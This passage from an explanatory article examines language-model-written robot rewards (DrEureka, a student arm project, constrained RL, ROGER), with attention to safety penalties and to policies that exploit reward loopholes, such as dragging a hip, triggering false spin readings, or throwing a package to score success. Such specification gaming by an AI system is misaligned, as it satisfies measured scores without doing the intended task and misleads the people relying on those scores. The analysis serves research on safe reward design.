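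Xue and colleagues removed the line about being conservative and repeated the training on 17 tasks. The average cost, a measure of safety violations, rose from 0.60 to 1.51, where anything up to 1 counts as safe. The number of safe tasks fell from 15 to 10. Removing a different line, apparently one that assigns the model a role, raised the average cost only to 0.68, so disturbing the prompt doesn't fully explain the effect. As with the robot dog, the safety instruction reduced task performance, though only slightly. The average task reward was 0.14 with the line and 0.17 without it.

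On five of the 17 tasks, the cost was lower without the cautious wording. The full system also checks each program against 100 known unsafe examples, all of which the program should flag, and against safe data, of which it should flag only a limited share. When Xue and colleagues kept the cautious wording but dropped these checks, the average cost rose to 1.45, almost as much as when they dropped the wording.

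This experiment is broader than the one with the robot dog, but both versions of its prompt stated the safety rule, so the result shows only what a request for extra caution adds to that rule. Ma and colleagues' prompt without the safety instruction didn't mention the danger at all. The tests also took place entirely in simulation.

A safety instruction seems to have less effect when it is given directly to a trained robot. *SafeStage* (2026) tested four policies that follow written instructions for handling objects. With the ordinary prompt, they completed the task in 34% of runs, but safely in only 10%. A general safety reminder helped slightly. Prompts written for the specific hazard made the overall results worse, and 73% of the successful runs still broke a safety requirement. In DrEureka, the instruction becomes part of the reward, so training applies it at every step. That may explain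 some of the difference, although the robots and tasks are very different.

Even when a language model gets detailed safety instructions for writing a reward, many of the resulting policies have faults. In *AnyBipe*, Yao, He and colleagues had language models write rewards for three two-legged robots, and every prompt included restrictions on contact forces, joint limits and torque. They then tested each policy automatically in simulation. Depending on the robot, 53% to 65% of policies passed a basic safety check for falls, collisions between the robot's own parts, and violations of joint and torque limits. Only 15% to 26% also passed a stricter check for hard footfalls, abrupt commands, high total torque and a tilted body.

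These figures show how often a policy fails when the prompt already names the restrictions, but not how much the restrictions helped, because there was no version without them. In the runs that Yao and colleagues illustrate, the best first-round policy for each of the three robots failed the basic check. The language model then received a list of the failed checks, and by the fifth round the best policy for each robot passed every check.

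## When a safe reward is not enough: DrEureka's simulator settings, robot hand and yoga ball

Ma and colleagues next kept the reward from the safety instruction fixed and varied the simulator's physics during training. Well-chosen ranges for friction, mass and other properties raised the robot dog's speed on a real floor from 1.21 to 1.66 m/s. With badly chosen ranges, 15 of 16 policies moved so violently that they were dangerous to run, even though training still rewarded them for a level body and smooth commands.

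### How DrEureka narrows the physics

Domain randomization requires someone to decide which physical properties to vary and how far. If the ranges are too narrow, the policy may depend on details of the simulator. If they are too wide, the policy trains in conditions where no controller could do the task. The simulator's limits don't help much, because it accepts any friction from zero upward.

GPT-4 knows roughly what friction does, but not what counts as a lot of it in a particular simulator. Ma and colleagues therefore first measure how much variation an existing policy can tolerate. They call the result a reward-aware physics prior, and it takes five steps:

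1. Start with the policy already trained on the safe reward under default physics.
2. Change one property, such as motor strength, and leave everything else at its default.
3. Run the policy without further training and check whether it still meets a preset success criterion.
4. Repeat this for values across a broad range, and record the lowest and highest at which the policy succeeds.
5. Do the same for every other property, then give GPT-4 all the limits and ask it to choose which properties to vary and over what ranges within them.

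Some of the figures for the robot dog, in the simulator's units, were:

| Property | Values tried | Limits given to GPT-4 | One of GPT-4's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Shift in center of mass | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Motor strength | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Change in gravity | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
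| Joint friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.005 |

Joint friction shows why GPT-4 needs the limits. The policy worked in only a thousandth of the range searched, which nobody could guess from the property's name. For floor friction, the method did not narrow the range at all. Taken literally, that result means the robot could run on a frictionless floor, which suggests that the setting describes only one of the two surfaces in contact.

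Another weakness of the method is that it changes only one property at a time. A policy that copes with weak motors and a heavy load separately may still fail when it meets both, which can happen during training. The limits also show which values the policy can handle, not which values occur in the real world, because nobody has measured the real floor. And the success criterion covers only the task, so a value can pass even if the robot strains its motors to succeed.

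GPT-4 wrote 16 sets of ranges and gave a reason for each choice. For example, it kept gravity changes small to imitate slight slopes. The prompt included a warning that more variation makes the task harder to learn. Ma and colleagues trained policies on all 16 sets and tested every policy on the real robot.

### Results on the track

The next table gives average results on the 5-meter track. Every row except the first uses the same GPT-4 reward.

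| Physics ranges used in training | Speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Human ranges, with the human-written reward | 1.32 m/s | 4.17 m |
| No variation | 1.21 m/s | 4.17 m |
| Human ranges | 1.35 m/s | 4.83 m |
| The full tolerated ranges | 1.43 m/s | 4.33 m |
| Random choices within the tolerated ranges | 0.98 m/s | 2.81 m |
| GPT-4's choices within the tolerated ranges, average of 16 | 1.66 m/s | 4.64 m |
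| GPT-4's choices within the tolerated ranges, best of 16 | 1.83 m/s | 5.00 m |
| GPT-4's choices from property names alone | 0.09 m/s | 0.31 m |
| GPT-4's choices from the original search ranges | 0.08 m/s | 0.28 m |

Ma and colleagues identified the best policy, which reached 1.83 m/s, by testing all 16 on the real robot, so comparing it with the human design's 1.32 m/s overstates DrEureka's advantage. The average of 1.66 m/s is the fairer comparison and is still higher than the human design's speed, though both figures varied a good deal between trials.

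Most of the improvement seems to come from the physics ranges. With the human-chosen ranges, GPT-4's reward and the human-written reward produced nearly the same speed, 1.35 and 1.32 m/s. GPT-4's choices within the limits also mattered, since random choices within the same limits did worse than no variation.

The robot trained on the full tolerated ranges was fairly fast, but it worked its motors harder. Ma and colleagues measured torque at the real robot's hips and found that policies trained on GPT-4's narrower ranges used less, a difference the speed figures don't show. They attribute the extra torque to the wide friction range.

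Ma and colleagues also tried two standard search methods, which adjust the ranges after each round of tests on the real robot. Within the tolerated ranges, these methods reached 1.46 and 1.28 m/s. When one of them ran without those limits, the robot didn't move forward at all. Ma and colleagues point out that such methods put unfinished policies on real hardware, which can be unsafe. DrEureka also put 16 untried policies on the robot, but it had the advantage that most of them were good.

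### Fifteen of sixteen

In the last two rows of the table, GPT-4 received no useful information about scale, only either a bare list of properties or the very broad ranges the search started with. In each case, 15 of the 16 resulting policies were jerky and dangerous on the real robot, and many immediately triggered the protection that cuts motor power. Ma and colleagues recorded all of these as 0 m/s over 0 meters.

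The speed of the one remaining policy in each group can therefore be calculated from the group's average. In one group, 15 of the 16 policies scored zero and the average was 0.09 m/s, so the last one ran at about 1.4 m/s, and it covered the whole track. The remaining policy in the other group ran at about 1.3 m/s. GPT-4 can find workable ranges without the limits, but it rarely does. The scores also don't show which failures were dangerous, because a robot that thrashes until its power cuts out gets the same zero as one that stands still.

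All 32 policies trained on the same safe reward. Ma and colleagues attribute the failures to ranges of simulator settings that made the task hard to learn. A penalty for jerky motion helps only if training finds a policy that scores well, and here training mostly didn't. The reward's smoothness factor is also mild, since a change of size 1 in the motor commands lowers the reward for that step by about 10%. A robot struggling against extreme physics may well lose less reward by jerking than by falling.

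These policies made visibly poor progress in training, which was some warning. But each policy is trained and scored under its own physics, so a low score can mean either a bad policy or a harder simulated world. Ma and colleagues concluded that they couldn't reliably pick the best policy in simulation, and they list the lack of a selection method among DrEureka's limitations. An obvious test would be to run every policy under the same simulated conditions and compare torque and jerkiness as well as speed. They report no such test, so they found the fault by running the policies on hardware.

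Motor protection is a poor way to catch a dangerous gait. DrEureka's policies send a target angle to each joint, which bypasses the robot's usual walking controller. The *GO1 User Manual* from the distributor MYBOTSHOP warns that direct joint control switches off the built-in balancing safeguards entirely, and tells users to suspend the robot from a frame before testing it. Unitree (2021), the software manual for the same robot, also tells users to hang the robot up before running the low-level examples. The power cutoff acts only after the dangerous motion has begun, and it would probably miss a bad gait that draws little power.

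Later systems give the language model better information at the start. *AURA* (2025) supplies a working randomization file with comments on each property, and the model may adjust the numbers but must keep the file's structure. *HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings from the real robot. It searches for physics settings that reproduce the recorded motion, then adjusts the ranges with the help of human feedback.

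Even so, a policy that succeeds in simulation can still fail on the real robot. Li and colleagues trained policies for the same box-lifting task in four simulators. In three of them, the policy succeeded in essentially every simulated run. On the real robot, two of those three policies succeeded in 8 of 10 trials and the third in only 2. The third was trained in a simulator where their system had trouble finding physics settings that kept the robot stable. Ten trials is a small sample, but the gap is large and did not show up in the simulated scores. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* argues that writing programs for robots is getting easier while trustworthy evidence about what they do remains hard to get, and both of these experiments fit that argument.

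### A robot hand and false speed readings

DrEureka's second task used the LEAP hand, a low-cost robot hand with three fingers, a thumb and 16 motorized joints. The hand had to turn a cube in its palm as many times as possible in 20 seconds. The policy received the current and past joint angles, but not the cube's position.

The simulator sometimes falsely reported extreme spin speeds. If the reward were proportional to spin, a single false reading of 100 radians per second would earn as much reward as 400 steps of turning the cube at 0.25. A policy could then learn to trigger false readings instead of turning the cube. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues told GPT-4 to aim for about 0.25 radians per second, adding that faster rotation was acceptable. They also capped the fitness score at that speed. People who knew about the simulator's fault thus closed this loophole before the search began,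 and it's hard to see how GPT-4 could have found it from the task description.

For a spin speed ω, GPT-4's final reward code gives

ω, if ω is at most 0.25

0.25 + (1 − exp(0.25 − ω)), if ω is higher

and then cuts off anything above 2.5. The cutoff never does anything. The part in parentheses is always less than 1, so the spin reward levels off at 1.25. The code also sets a penalty coefficient of −2.5 for angular velocity and never uses it. Neither mistake produces an error message, and a quick reader might count both lines as safeguards.

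The leveling off limits the damage from false high readings, since even a reading of 1,000 earns at most 1.25 points. But the formula for low speeds has no lower limit, so a false reading of −1,000 would subtract 1,000 points. The human-written reward for the same task limits spin in both directions. Ma and colleagues don't report whether the false readings went in both directions.

They also say the policy is not explicitly rewarded for spinning faster than 0.25 radians per second, but the code does reward faster spinning. At 1 radian per second the spin reward is 0.78, about three times its value at the target speed. A false high reading can therefore still earn up to five times as much reward as correct behavior.

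The rest of the reward subtracts points when the cube slides or falls and when the fingers move far from their starting position. The prompt also asked for a smooth and steady policy, but the code has no term for abrupt commands. It also doesn't penalize motor torque or the work the motors do, while the human-written reward penalizes both. Either GPT-4 left the smoothness requirement out of the code, or it was lost during the search.

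The reward-aware physics prior seems to have contributed less here than it did for the robot dog. The search began with fairly narrow ranges and did not change those for hand friction, joint stiffness or the cube's mass (0.01 to 1 kilogram). It helped that the prompt gave the real cube's measured mass, 0.046 kilograms, and GPT-4 chose a range of 0.04 to 0.05.

| Policy on the real hand | Rotation in 20 seconds | Time before dropping the cube |
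|---|---|---|
| Human design | 3.24 radians | 20.0 seconds |
| DrEureka, average | 4.67 radians | 16.3 seconds |
| DrEureka, best | 9.39 radians | 20.0 seconds |

The best policy turned the cube about one and a half times, compared with half a turn for the human design, and kept hold of it for the full 20 seconds. The average policy turned the cube 44% further than the human design, but some policies dropped it. Ma and colleagues say that policies on this task tend to do very well or very badly. Using an untested policy would therefore carry a real risk of a dropped cube, which the headline figure of nearly three times the rotation doesn't reflect.

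### The yoga ball

In the third task, the robot dog had to balance and walk on a yoga ball. No one had written a reward or physics ranges for this before, so the task was a better test of what GPT-4 could do without an example to match.

The safety instruction was broader than the one for running. It told GPT-4 to "prioritize safety, robustness, and feasibility over performance" and to penalize unsafe or infeasible actions, along with jittery or fast ones that might burn out the motors. It also told GPT-4 to multiply the torque readings by about 0.00001 if it used them. The torques in this simulator came from a neural network trained on data from the real robot, so GPT-4 could not work out their usual size from the code. Without this hint, a torque penalty could easily have outweighed the other reward terms.

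GPT-4's final reward doesn't use torque at all. It adds up four terms:

- up to about 1.5 points per step for keeping the body at least two ball radii above the ground, with a tiny bonus for extra height
- up to 2 points for keeping the feet close to the top of the ball
- a penalty equal to the average change in the motor commands
- a penalty of 0.3 times the average size of the commands

The last term is a rough substitute for a torque penalty. But each command is a target joint angle, and the torque needed to reach or hold that angle depends on the load, so a leg can need high torque even when its command hardly changes. None of DrEureka's three published final rewards includes a torque term, although New Atlas, a technology magazine, reported that GPT-4's safety functions kept the robot's motors from being over-torqued.

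During the search, GPT-4 raised the weight of the smoothness penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 1. Ma and colleagues published training statistics for the first two versions, from which one can calculate how abrupt the commands were. Between these versions, the average change per step at the end of training fell from about 3.0 to 1.8, while the time on the ball rose from 238 steps to 904. GPT-4 also doubled the height reward, so these changes can't be attributed to the smoothness penalty alone. The search favored smoother movement even though it ranked programs only by performance, probably because the fitness score gives one point for every step on the ball and an abrupt movement can throw the robot off. A running robot, by contrast, can gain speed by dragging its hip.

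The physics was a harder problem because the simulator treats the ball as solid and rigid, while a real yoga ball is hollow and changes shape under the robot's feet. Ma and colleagues explained this to GPT-4, which then varied the ball's bounciness and friction widely. That may make a policy more tolerant, but the simulated ball stays rigid whatever the values. GPT-4 also received a much narrower range for motor strength than it had for running (0.9 to 1.1 times normal, compared with 0.5 to 2), so the same robot has far less margin for error on a ball.

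For the lab tests, the team loosely leashed the robot to a person standing at the center of the room, and the ball could move within 1 meter of that point. The person held the leash parallel to the floor so that it gave no upward support, but it could still stop the robot from drifting, which is part of staying on a ball. The robot stayed on for an average of 15.4 seconds, compared with 10.7 in simulation. The simulated robot also had to cope with changing physics and random pushes, so the higher real-world figure doesn't mean reality was easier than the simulator.

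Outdoors, the robot kept going for more than four minutes on surfaces that included grass, sidewalks and wooden bridges, with extra controls limiting its speed. It also recovered when people kicked the ball or let the air out. Ma and colleagues give no average for the outdoor runs, but judging by the lab average, four minutes was probably far from typical. Their project page, *Language Model Guided Sim-To-Real Transfer*, also shows several falls. GPT-4 received no information about any failures on the real robot, and Ma and colleagues suggest such feedback as a future improvement.

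## A simulated robot arm: safety penalties added after the reward is written

Ma and colleagues objected to adding safety terms to a finished reward, partly because a term that is too large can make a robot overly cautious, but they didn't test the idea. Zichen Yuan and Sophia Huang, two Stanford students, tested it on a simulated robot arm in *Physics-Blind Reward Hacking*. On one task, the added penalties made the arm's motion much gentler with almost no loss in performance. On another, the arm almost stopped performing the task, and one kind of unsafe command replaced another.

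This is a course project on two simulated tasks. The students don't report repeating any training run, so small differences in their results mean little. The project probably dates from spring 2026, although its footer gives the year as 2025. It cites a paper from July 2025, after a spring course that year would have ended. Stanford's *cs224r final projects* lists it under the mentor Tian Gao, who was a teaching assistant for the spring 2026 course according to Stanford's *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Reports for that course were due in June.

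### Tasks and measurements

In the pick-and-place task, the arm has to grasp an object, which Yuan and Huang treated as fragile, and carry it to a target. In the sliding task, the arm has to push an object so that it slides to the target. GPT-4o wrote the rewards, either in a single attempt or through a loop like Eureka's. Each policy was trained for up to 500,000 steps and then tested in 100 runs.

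Besides the success rate, Yuan and Huang calculated the correlation between a run's total reward and whether the run succeeded. A value near 1 means successful runs earn clearly more reward than failed ones, while a value near 0 means total reward is barely related to success.

They measured safety with two stand-ins. An action violation is a step on which the arm's command exceeds a threshold. A jerk violation is a step on which the command differs from the previous step's by more than a threshold. They don't give the thresholds and didn't measure forces, torques or collisions.

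### A near miss that pays almost as well as a hit

GPT-4o's single-attempt reward for pick-and-place was

R = 1 if d < 0.05, and −d otherwise

where d is the distance from the object to the target in meters. For sliding, GPT-4o wrote

R = −d − 0.01 |a|

where |a| is the size of the command. This reward has no bonus for success. Suppose that 5 centimeters also counts as success here. An object that stops 6 centimeters from the target then earns −0.06 points per step, and one that stops at 4 centimeters earns −0.04, ignoring the command. Under the pick-and-place reward, the same two positions earn −0.06 and 1.

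Adding up the reward over a run makes success and failure even harder to tell apart, because the starting distance varies. If the target is 10 centimeters away and the arm never touches the object, a 50-step run earns −5 points. In another 50-step run, the target is 40 centimeters away. The object averages 30 centimeters from the target for 20 steps, then rests 2 centimeters from it for the other 30. This run succeeds but earns −6.6 points, less than the failed run. A bonus of 1 point for each step at the target would raise its total to 23.4.

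The correlation for this reward was 0.28, and the policy succeeded in 14% of runs. Yuan and Huang call the reward misaligned, meaning that a policy can increase it without reliably solving the task. But the best policy under this formula would still bring the object to the target quickly. The reward seems to give poor guidance over the last few centimeters, which is a different fault from the loophole that let a robot dog drag its hip.

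### What refinement improved

With the Eureka-style loop, the correlation on the sliding task rose to 0.87 and success rose from 14% to 64%. Part of the rise in correlation is automatic, because the correlation depends on how evenly the runs divide into successes and failures. If the reward gap between successful and failed runs had stayed the same relative to the scatter, the higher success rate would have raised the correlation only to about 0.37. Most of the rise therefore reflects an increase in that gap.

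Safety improved less consistently. On the sliding task, action violations fell from 15.6% to 11.9% of steps, but jerk violations rose from 8.8% to 14.3%. The arm has to speed up sharply to strike the object, so some of that increase may be a result of the arm succeeding at the task. On pick-and-place, action violations fell from 34.1% to 15.5% and jerk violations fell from 31.8% to 24.4%.

A correlation with success can't show whether the arm handles the object roughly. The correlation can be nearly perfect even if the arm slams the object down on the target in every successful run and never moves it in the others.

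### Three remedies

Yuan and Huang then tried three ways of making the policies safer or harder to mislead. One was a reward ensemble. GPT-4o wrote three rewards independently, and the arm received the lowest of the three scores at each step:

R = min(R₁, R₂, R₃)

A motion that exploits a mistake in one program will probably score badly under another. The method doesn't help when all three programs lack the same constraint, which is a real possibility when the same model writes all three for the same task.

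Another remedy kept the policy close to a reference policy. Training maximized

(expected total reward) − β × D(π, π_ref)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently the new policy π and the reference policy π_ref choose their actions. It is zero when they behave identically. The reference policy had trained on a reward that pays only for success.

The remaining remedy added penalties for physical quantities:

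R_safe = R − c × Σ max(0, vᵢ − τᵢ)²

Here each v is a measured quantity, such as the size of the command, its jerk or the speed of the object, and τ is that quantity's threshold. There is no penalty below the threshold. With c = 1, the penalty is 0.01 points for exceeding the threshold by 0.1 and 1 point for exceeding it by 1. Other penalties covered dropping the object and slamming it on the table.

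| Method | Task | Success | Correlation | Action violations | Jerk violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | Pick-and-place | 37% | 0.88 | 34.1% | 31.8% |
| Refined reward | Pick-and-place | 52% | 0.96 | 15.5% | 24.4% |
| Reference policy, β = 0.01 | Pick-and-place | 93% | 0.72 | 23.3% | 57.5% |
| Ensemble | Pick-and-place | 4% | 0.97 | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Physics penalties, c = 1 | Pick-and-place | 3% | 0.99 | 59.2% | 0.1% |
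| Single attempt | Sliding | 14% | 0.28 | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| Refined reward | Sliding | 64% | 0.87 | 11.9% | 14.3% |
| Reference policy, β = 0.01 | Sliding | 58% | 0.87 | 2.2% | 9.9% |
| Ensemble | Sliding | 52% | 0.79 | 7.1% | 9.5% |
| Physics penalties, c = 1 | Sliding | 62% | 0.82 | 2.9% | 4.8% |

On the sliding task, the physics penalties cut action violations by about three quarters and jerk violations by two thirds compared with the refined reward, while success fell only from 64% to 62%.

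### One hazard in place of another

On pick-and-place, the same penalties reduced success from 52% to 3%. Yuan and Huang explain that grasping takes repeated contact, lifting and corrective movements, which the penalties discourage. The scale of the terms may have made this worse. Under GPT-4o's single-attempt reward, bringing the object a centimeter closer adds 0.01 points per step, and exceeding one threshold by 0.1 subtracts the same amount. The arm also has to lift something before it can be penalized for a drop, and early in training most lifts probably end in a drop.

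The arm failed at its task and was still unsafe. Jerk violations almost vanished, but action violations rose from 15.5% to 59.2% of steps. Yuan and Huang don't discuss this rise. The arm may have given large commands and held them steady, which would break the action limit at every step but never the jerk limit. The squared penalty may also have encouraged small violations, since slightly exceeding a threshold adds almost no penalty but still counts as a violation.

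In the videos, this policy looked too cautious and "visually safe", with failed grasps and smooth motion. Only the measurements showed the oversized commands.

The ensemble policy had the fewest violations on pick-and-place but succeeded in only 4% of runs. An arm that barely attempts the task gives few abrupt commands, so a low violation rate needs to be read alongside the success rate. With the reference policy, success rose to 93%, but jerk violations more than doubled, to 57.5% of steps, because the reference had learned only to succeed and had no incentive to move gently.

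The results on one task fit Ma and colleagues' warning about oversized penalties, but the results on the other don't. Neither set of results shows whether GPT-4o would have balanced the terms better if it had written them all at once. Yuan and Huang's author contributions list includes safety-prompting experiments, which might have answered this, but they report no results from those experiments.

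### How much the weights matter

The students also varied the strength of two remedies. Each entry in this table is a success rate.

| Setting | Pick-and-place | Sliding |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, β = 0.01 | 93% | 58% |
| Reference policy, β = 0.1 | 17% | 6% |
| Reference policy, β = 1 | 4% | 0% |
| Physics penalties, c = 0.1 | 27% | 47% |
| Physics penalties, c = 1 | 3% | 62% |
| Physics penalties, c = 10 | 3% | 0% |

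On the sliding task, the penalties worked well at one weight but stopped the arm from succeeding at ten times that weight. On pick-and-place, even the smallest weight tested roughly halved the success rate, though a smaller one, such as 0.01, might have worked. A language model can also choose the wrong weight, and coding agents have written penalties that were weighted too heavily.

The sliding results also suggest that the success rates are noisy. A weaker penalty should interfere less with the task, yet success was 15 percentage points lower at c = 0.1 than at c = 1. If that gap comes from chance differences between training runs, the improvement from 37% to 52% on pick-and-place could be chance too. The drop from 52% to 3% is much less likely to be chance.

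Yuan and Huang describe the reference policy as a source of known ways to solve the task. If it did solve the task, a policy forced to stay very close to it should have solved it too, but with β = 1 the success rates were 4% and 0%. Either the reference policy rarely succeeded or the strong β term disrupted learning. Yuan and Huang don't report how well the reference policy performed by itself.

### Setting a limit instead of a weight

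A penalty weight sets how much each violation reduces the reward, but it doesn't specify how many violations will occur. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that fixed weights are therefore a poor choice for non-negotiable requirements. Their argument is about machine learning in general, and they use a small problem to show that the right weight may not exist.

The problem is to choose an angle x between 0 and 90 degrees that makes cos(x) as small as possible while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30 degrees. Replacing the limit with a penalty of weight c means minimizing cos(x) + c sin(x) instead, and no value of c makes 30 degrees the best angle. If c is below 1, the best angle is 90 degrees, where sin(x) is 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, the best angle is 0 degrees, which satisfies the limit but makes cos(x) as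 large as possible.

Constrained reinforcement learning puts the limit into the problem itself:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the expected total reward of policy π, J_C is its expected total cost and d is the limit. The cost might be 1 for every step on which the arm moves too fast and 0 otherwise. A robot with several requirements has a separate cost and limit for each.

A common way to solve this gives each constraint a multiplier, λ. The policy trains on the reward minus λ times the cost, and after each round of training the multiplier changes:

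λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d))

where η sets how fast it moves. Suppose the cost is the share of steps that break a rule, the limit is 1%, and η is 10. If λ starts at 0 and the policy breaks the rule on 6% of steps, λ rises to 0.5. If the next policy breaks it on 3% of steps, λ rises to 0.7. Once violations fall to 0.5%, λ drops slightly, to 0.65, and the policy can give a little more attention to its task. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the multiplier as the "price" of breaking the constraint. With η set to 0 the price never moves, and the method turns back into a fixed penalty.

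A person still has to choose η, but a poor choice mainly affects how well training solves the problem, rather than changing the problem itself as a poor penalty weight does. On a simple classification task, Ramirez and colleagues found that the multiplier method met its target for values of η that differed by orders of magnitude, while none of the fixed penalty weights they tried from the same range met it.

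They also argue that a stated limit helps accountability, because anyone can check whether a robot stayed within it and see when somebody relaxes it. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement just as much but looks like routine tuning. The argument applies well to reward code. In a Eureka-style loop, the prompt even suggests that the language model rescale or drop reward terms between rounds. The model could not change a limit kept outside the reward code.

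### An arm with speed limits

Yuan and Huang also list an implementation of constrained learning among their contributions, again without results. The closest available test on an arm is in *PPO-EAL* by Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), who trained a simulated Franka arm to bring its gripper to random positions and orientations. They limited joint and gripper speeds to 90% of what the arm allows, and let the policy exceed each limit on at most 0.1% of steps.

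With ordinary training, which didn't enforce the speed limit, the gripper exceeded it on 2.9% of steps. With the version of the method that had the steadiest multiplier, the gripper exceeded it on 0.08% of steps and the reward was 33.7, compared with 18.5 for ordinary training. A limit can't raise the best achievable reward, so ordinary training must have produced a poor policy. The result still shows that a safety limit doesn't have to reduce performance in practice.

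Ding and colleagues then took a policy trained in simulation and ran it on a real arm, which had to fit a gear onto a shaft and mesh its teeth. They report higher success and lower peak contact force. This task involves the kind of contact that Yuan and Huang's penalties suppressed, though the robots, thresholds and training methods differ.

Training also sometimes failed to satisfy very strict constraints, as when Ding and colleagues allowed a simulated quadruped to exceed its torque limit on only 0.001% of steps. A limit of "at most 0.1% of steps" permits some violations by design. *Physical AI* notes that a constraint on expected cost can't guarantee that any individual action is safe. A policy can satisfy the constraint and still make one very dangerous movement.

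### Eleven constraints for seven robots

In the same year that Eureka appeared, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) showed the value of constraints for training robots to walk. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, they trained six kinds of quadruped and one humanoid in simulation with three reward terms and 11 constraints. The rewards covered following a speed command, low torque and smooth commands. Earlier controllers for walking robots often used ten or more reward terms, and tuning their weights could take months. For each robot, Kim and colleagues changed only one reward weight and some limits that depend on the robot's size and shape.

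They added a term proportional to log(d − J_C) for each constraint instead of a multiplier. This term changes little while the cost J_C is far below its limit d, and falls steeply as the cost approaches the limit. A satisfied constraint therefore hardly affects training, but a policy that drifts toward the limit is heavily penalized.

One constraint limited contact between the ground and anything other than a foot, and collisions between the robot's own parts. Another kept the body within a range of heights and tilts. Either would probably have ruled out the gait of DrEureka's robot dog, which ran on three feet and a hip. One of the seven robots was the same model, the Unitree Go1. In simulation, the Go1's policy made forbidden contact on 0.8% of steps, below the 2.5% limit.

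Kim and colleagues also checked some of the limits on a real robot, which few studies of language-model rewards have done. They recorded about 25 minutes of outdoor walking by their quadruped Raibo. On average, a joint was outside its permitted torque range 0.2% of the time, or about 3 seconds of the walk. This satisfies the constraint, which again had a limit of 2.5%. They couldn't check the constraints on body height or contact on the robot because its sensors don't measure those directly.

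### A robot that learned to walk without falling

Most constrained methods allow the policy to break limits while it is learning. This hardly matters in simulation, but a heavy robot learning in the real world can't withstand many falls. A multiplier that starts near zero may need several updates before it is large enough to prevent a fall.

ROGER, the weight-adjusting method from *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, avoids this delay by computing the weights directly. For each limit τᵢ, it takes an estimate pᵢ of the corresponding penalty, such as how far the body tilts, with an allowance for random exploration. It then computes

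Δ = min(1, Σ (pᵢ/τᵢ)²)

and gives the task reward a weight of 1 − Δ. The penalties share the remaining weight, most of it going to whichever is closest to its limit.

If the body's sideways tilt is at half its limit and nothing else is wrong, Δ is 0.25, so speed gets 75% of the weight. At 90% of the limit, speed gets 19%. At the limit, speed has no weight, and the robot learns only to reduce its tilt. The weights change within a single stride, so the robot can learn to go faster when it is stable and to steady itself when it is not.

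The researchers compared methods on a simulated Unitree B1, a 60-kilogram four-legged robot. They limited its tilt to 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, both sideways and front to back.

| Method | What happened during training | Final speed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for speed only | Tilts of more than 30 degrees | about 0.6 m/s |
| Fixed penalties, best weights found | 3 violations in 25,000 steps | about 0.3 m/s |
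| Multiplier | Tilts of about 20 degrees | not stated |
| Ignoring speed whenever a limit is exceeded | No violations in 25,000 steps | about 0.3 m/s |
| ROGER | 1 violation in 50,000 steps | 0.6 m/s |

The fixed penalties did well here and can be quite safe, but finding the right weights took a search over many values. When the weights were too small, the robot often fell during training, and when they were large, it usually walked slowly.

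The team then trained a physical B1 from scratch. It completed five trials of 300 short episodes without falling, and each trial took almost an hour. After about 40 minutes it walked at 0.3 m/s. Slack ropes connected it to a wheeled frame that would have caught it but didn't help it balance. The robot learned to take short steps with little foot lift, probably because longer steps were more likely to tip it over while it was still learning.

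Five trials is a small sample. The theory behind ROGER also assumes that the best way of moving incurs no penalty and that small changes in the policy don't cause sudden changes in behavior. A simulated one-legged hopper violates these assumptions. ROGER reduced the hopper's torque and tilt compared with the standard reward, but couldn't guarantee that the hopper wouldn't fall.

### Who names the limit

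With any of these methods, somebody still has to decide what to limit and where. The physical B1 learned with limits only on its tilt. It could have overworked its motors or stamped its feet without changing any penalty weight, as long as its body stayed level.

Xue and colleagues supplied a safety rule in their prompt, and a language model wrote the code for the constraint. Kim and colleagues read the permitted joint speeds and torques automatically from files that describe each robot's hardware, but such files don't list the ways of walking that people would find unacceptable. For the humanoid robot Atlas, the team used online videos of the robot to set the range of the hip joints by hand, so that it wouldn't spread its legs too far apart as it walked.

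## A humanoid that throws the package: success scores and video review

Stating a constraint in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the trained robot will follow it. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5 an instruction for a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to the goal. When they ran Eureka's search on this instruction, the humanoid learned to throw the package. The trained policies still got the package to the goal in 95% of runs.

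Lee and colleagues compared Eureka with their own system, Reward Design Agent (RDA). RDA uses a vision-language model to review images of each trained robot and describe which parts of the instruction the robot didn't follow.

### What counts as delivery

The package is a box 80 centimeters on each side, and its target is roughly 2 meters away. The density in the simulator code implies a weight of only about 2.6 kilograms, so the box is bulky but easy to throw. The run ends in success once the center of the box is within 10 centimeters of the target, measured horizontally. Success doesn't depend on the box's height, its speed or how it got there, so even a box still in the air above the target would count.

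The task comes from *HumanoidBench* (2024), a set of simulated humanoid tasks without written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote the instruction themselves. The benchmark's human-written reward is

R = −3D − 0.1H + S + min(1, z) + 1000 × success

where D is the distance from the package to the target, H is the sum of the distances from the two hands to the package, S is a score for standing stably and z is the height of the package. Nothing in this formula favors pushing. Lifting the box off the floor earns up to 0.6 extra points per step.

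Robots trained on the human-written reward walked to the box but never delivered it. The comparison is a little unfair to the human designers, because their reward encourages lifting and Lee and colleagues judged the result against an instruction to push. The reward also seems very hard to learn from. In *HumanoidBench*, three training algorithms, including the one Lee and colleagues used, all scored thousands of points below zero, against a target of 1,500. The human-written reward therefore failed mainly because the robot didn't learn the task, while Eureka's robot learned it in the wrong way.

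### Why the statistics gave no warning

Eureka used the same language model, instruction and computing budget as RDA. After each round, GPT-5 received the usual success rate and component statistics, with a prompt to maximize task success and fix the reported failures. The success rate was 95%, so there were hardly any failures to report.

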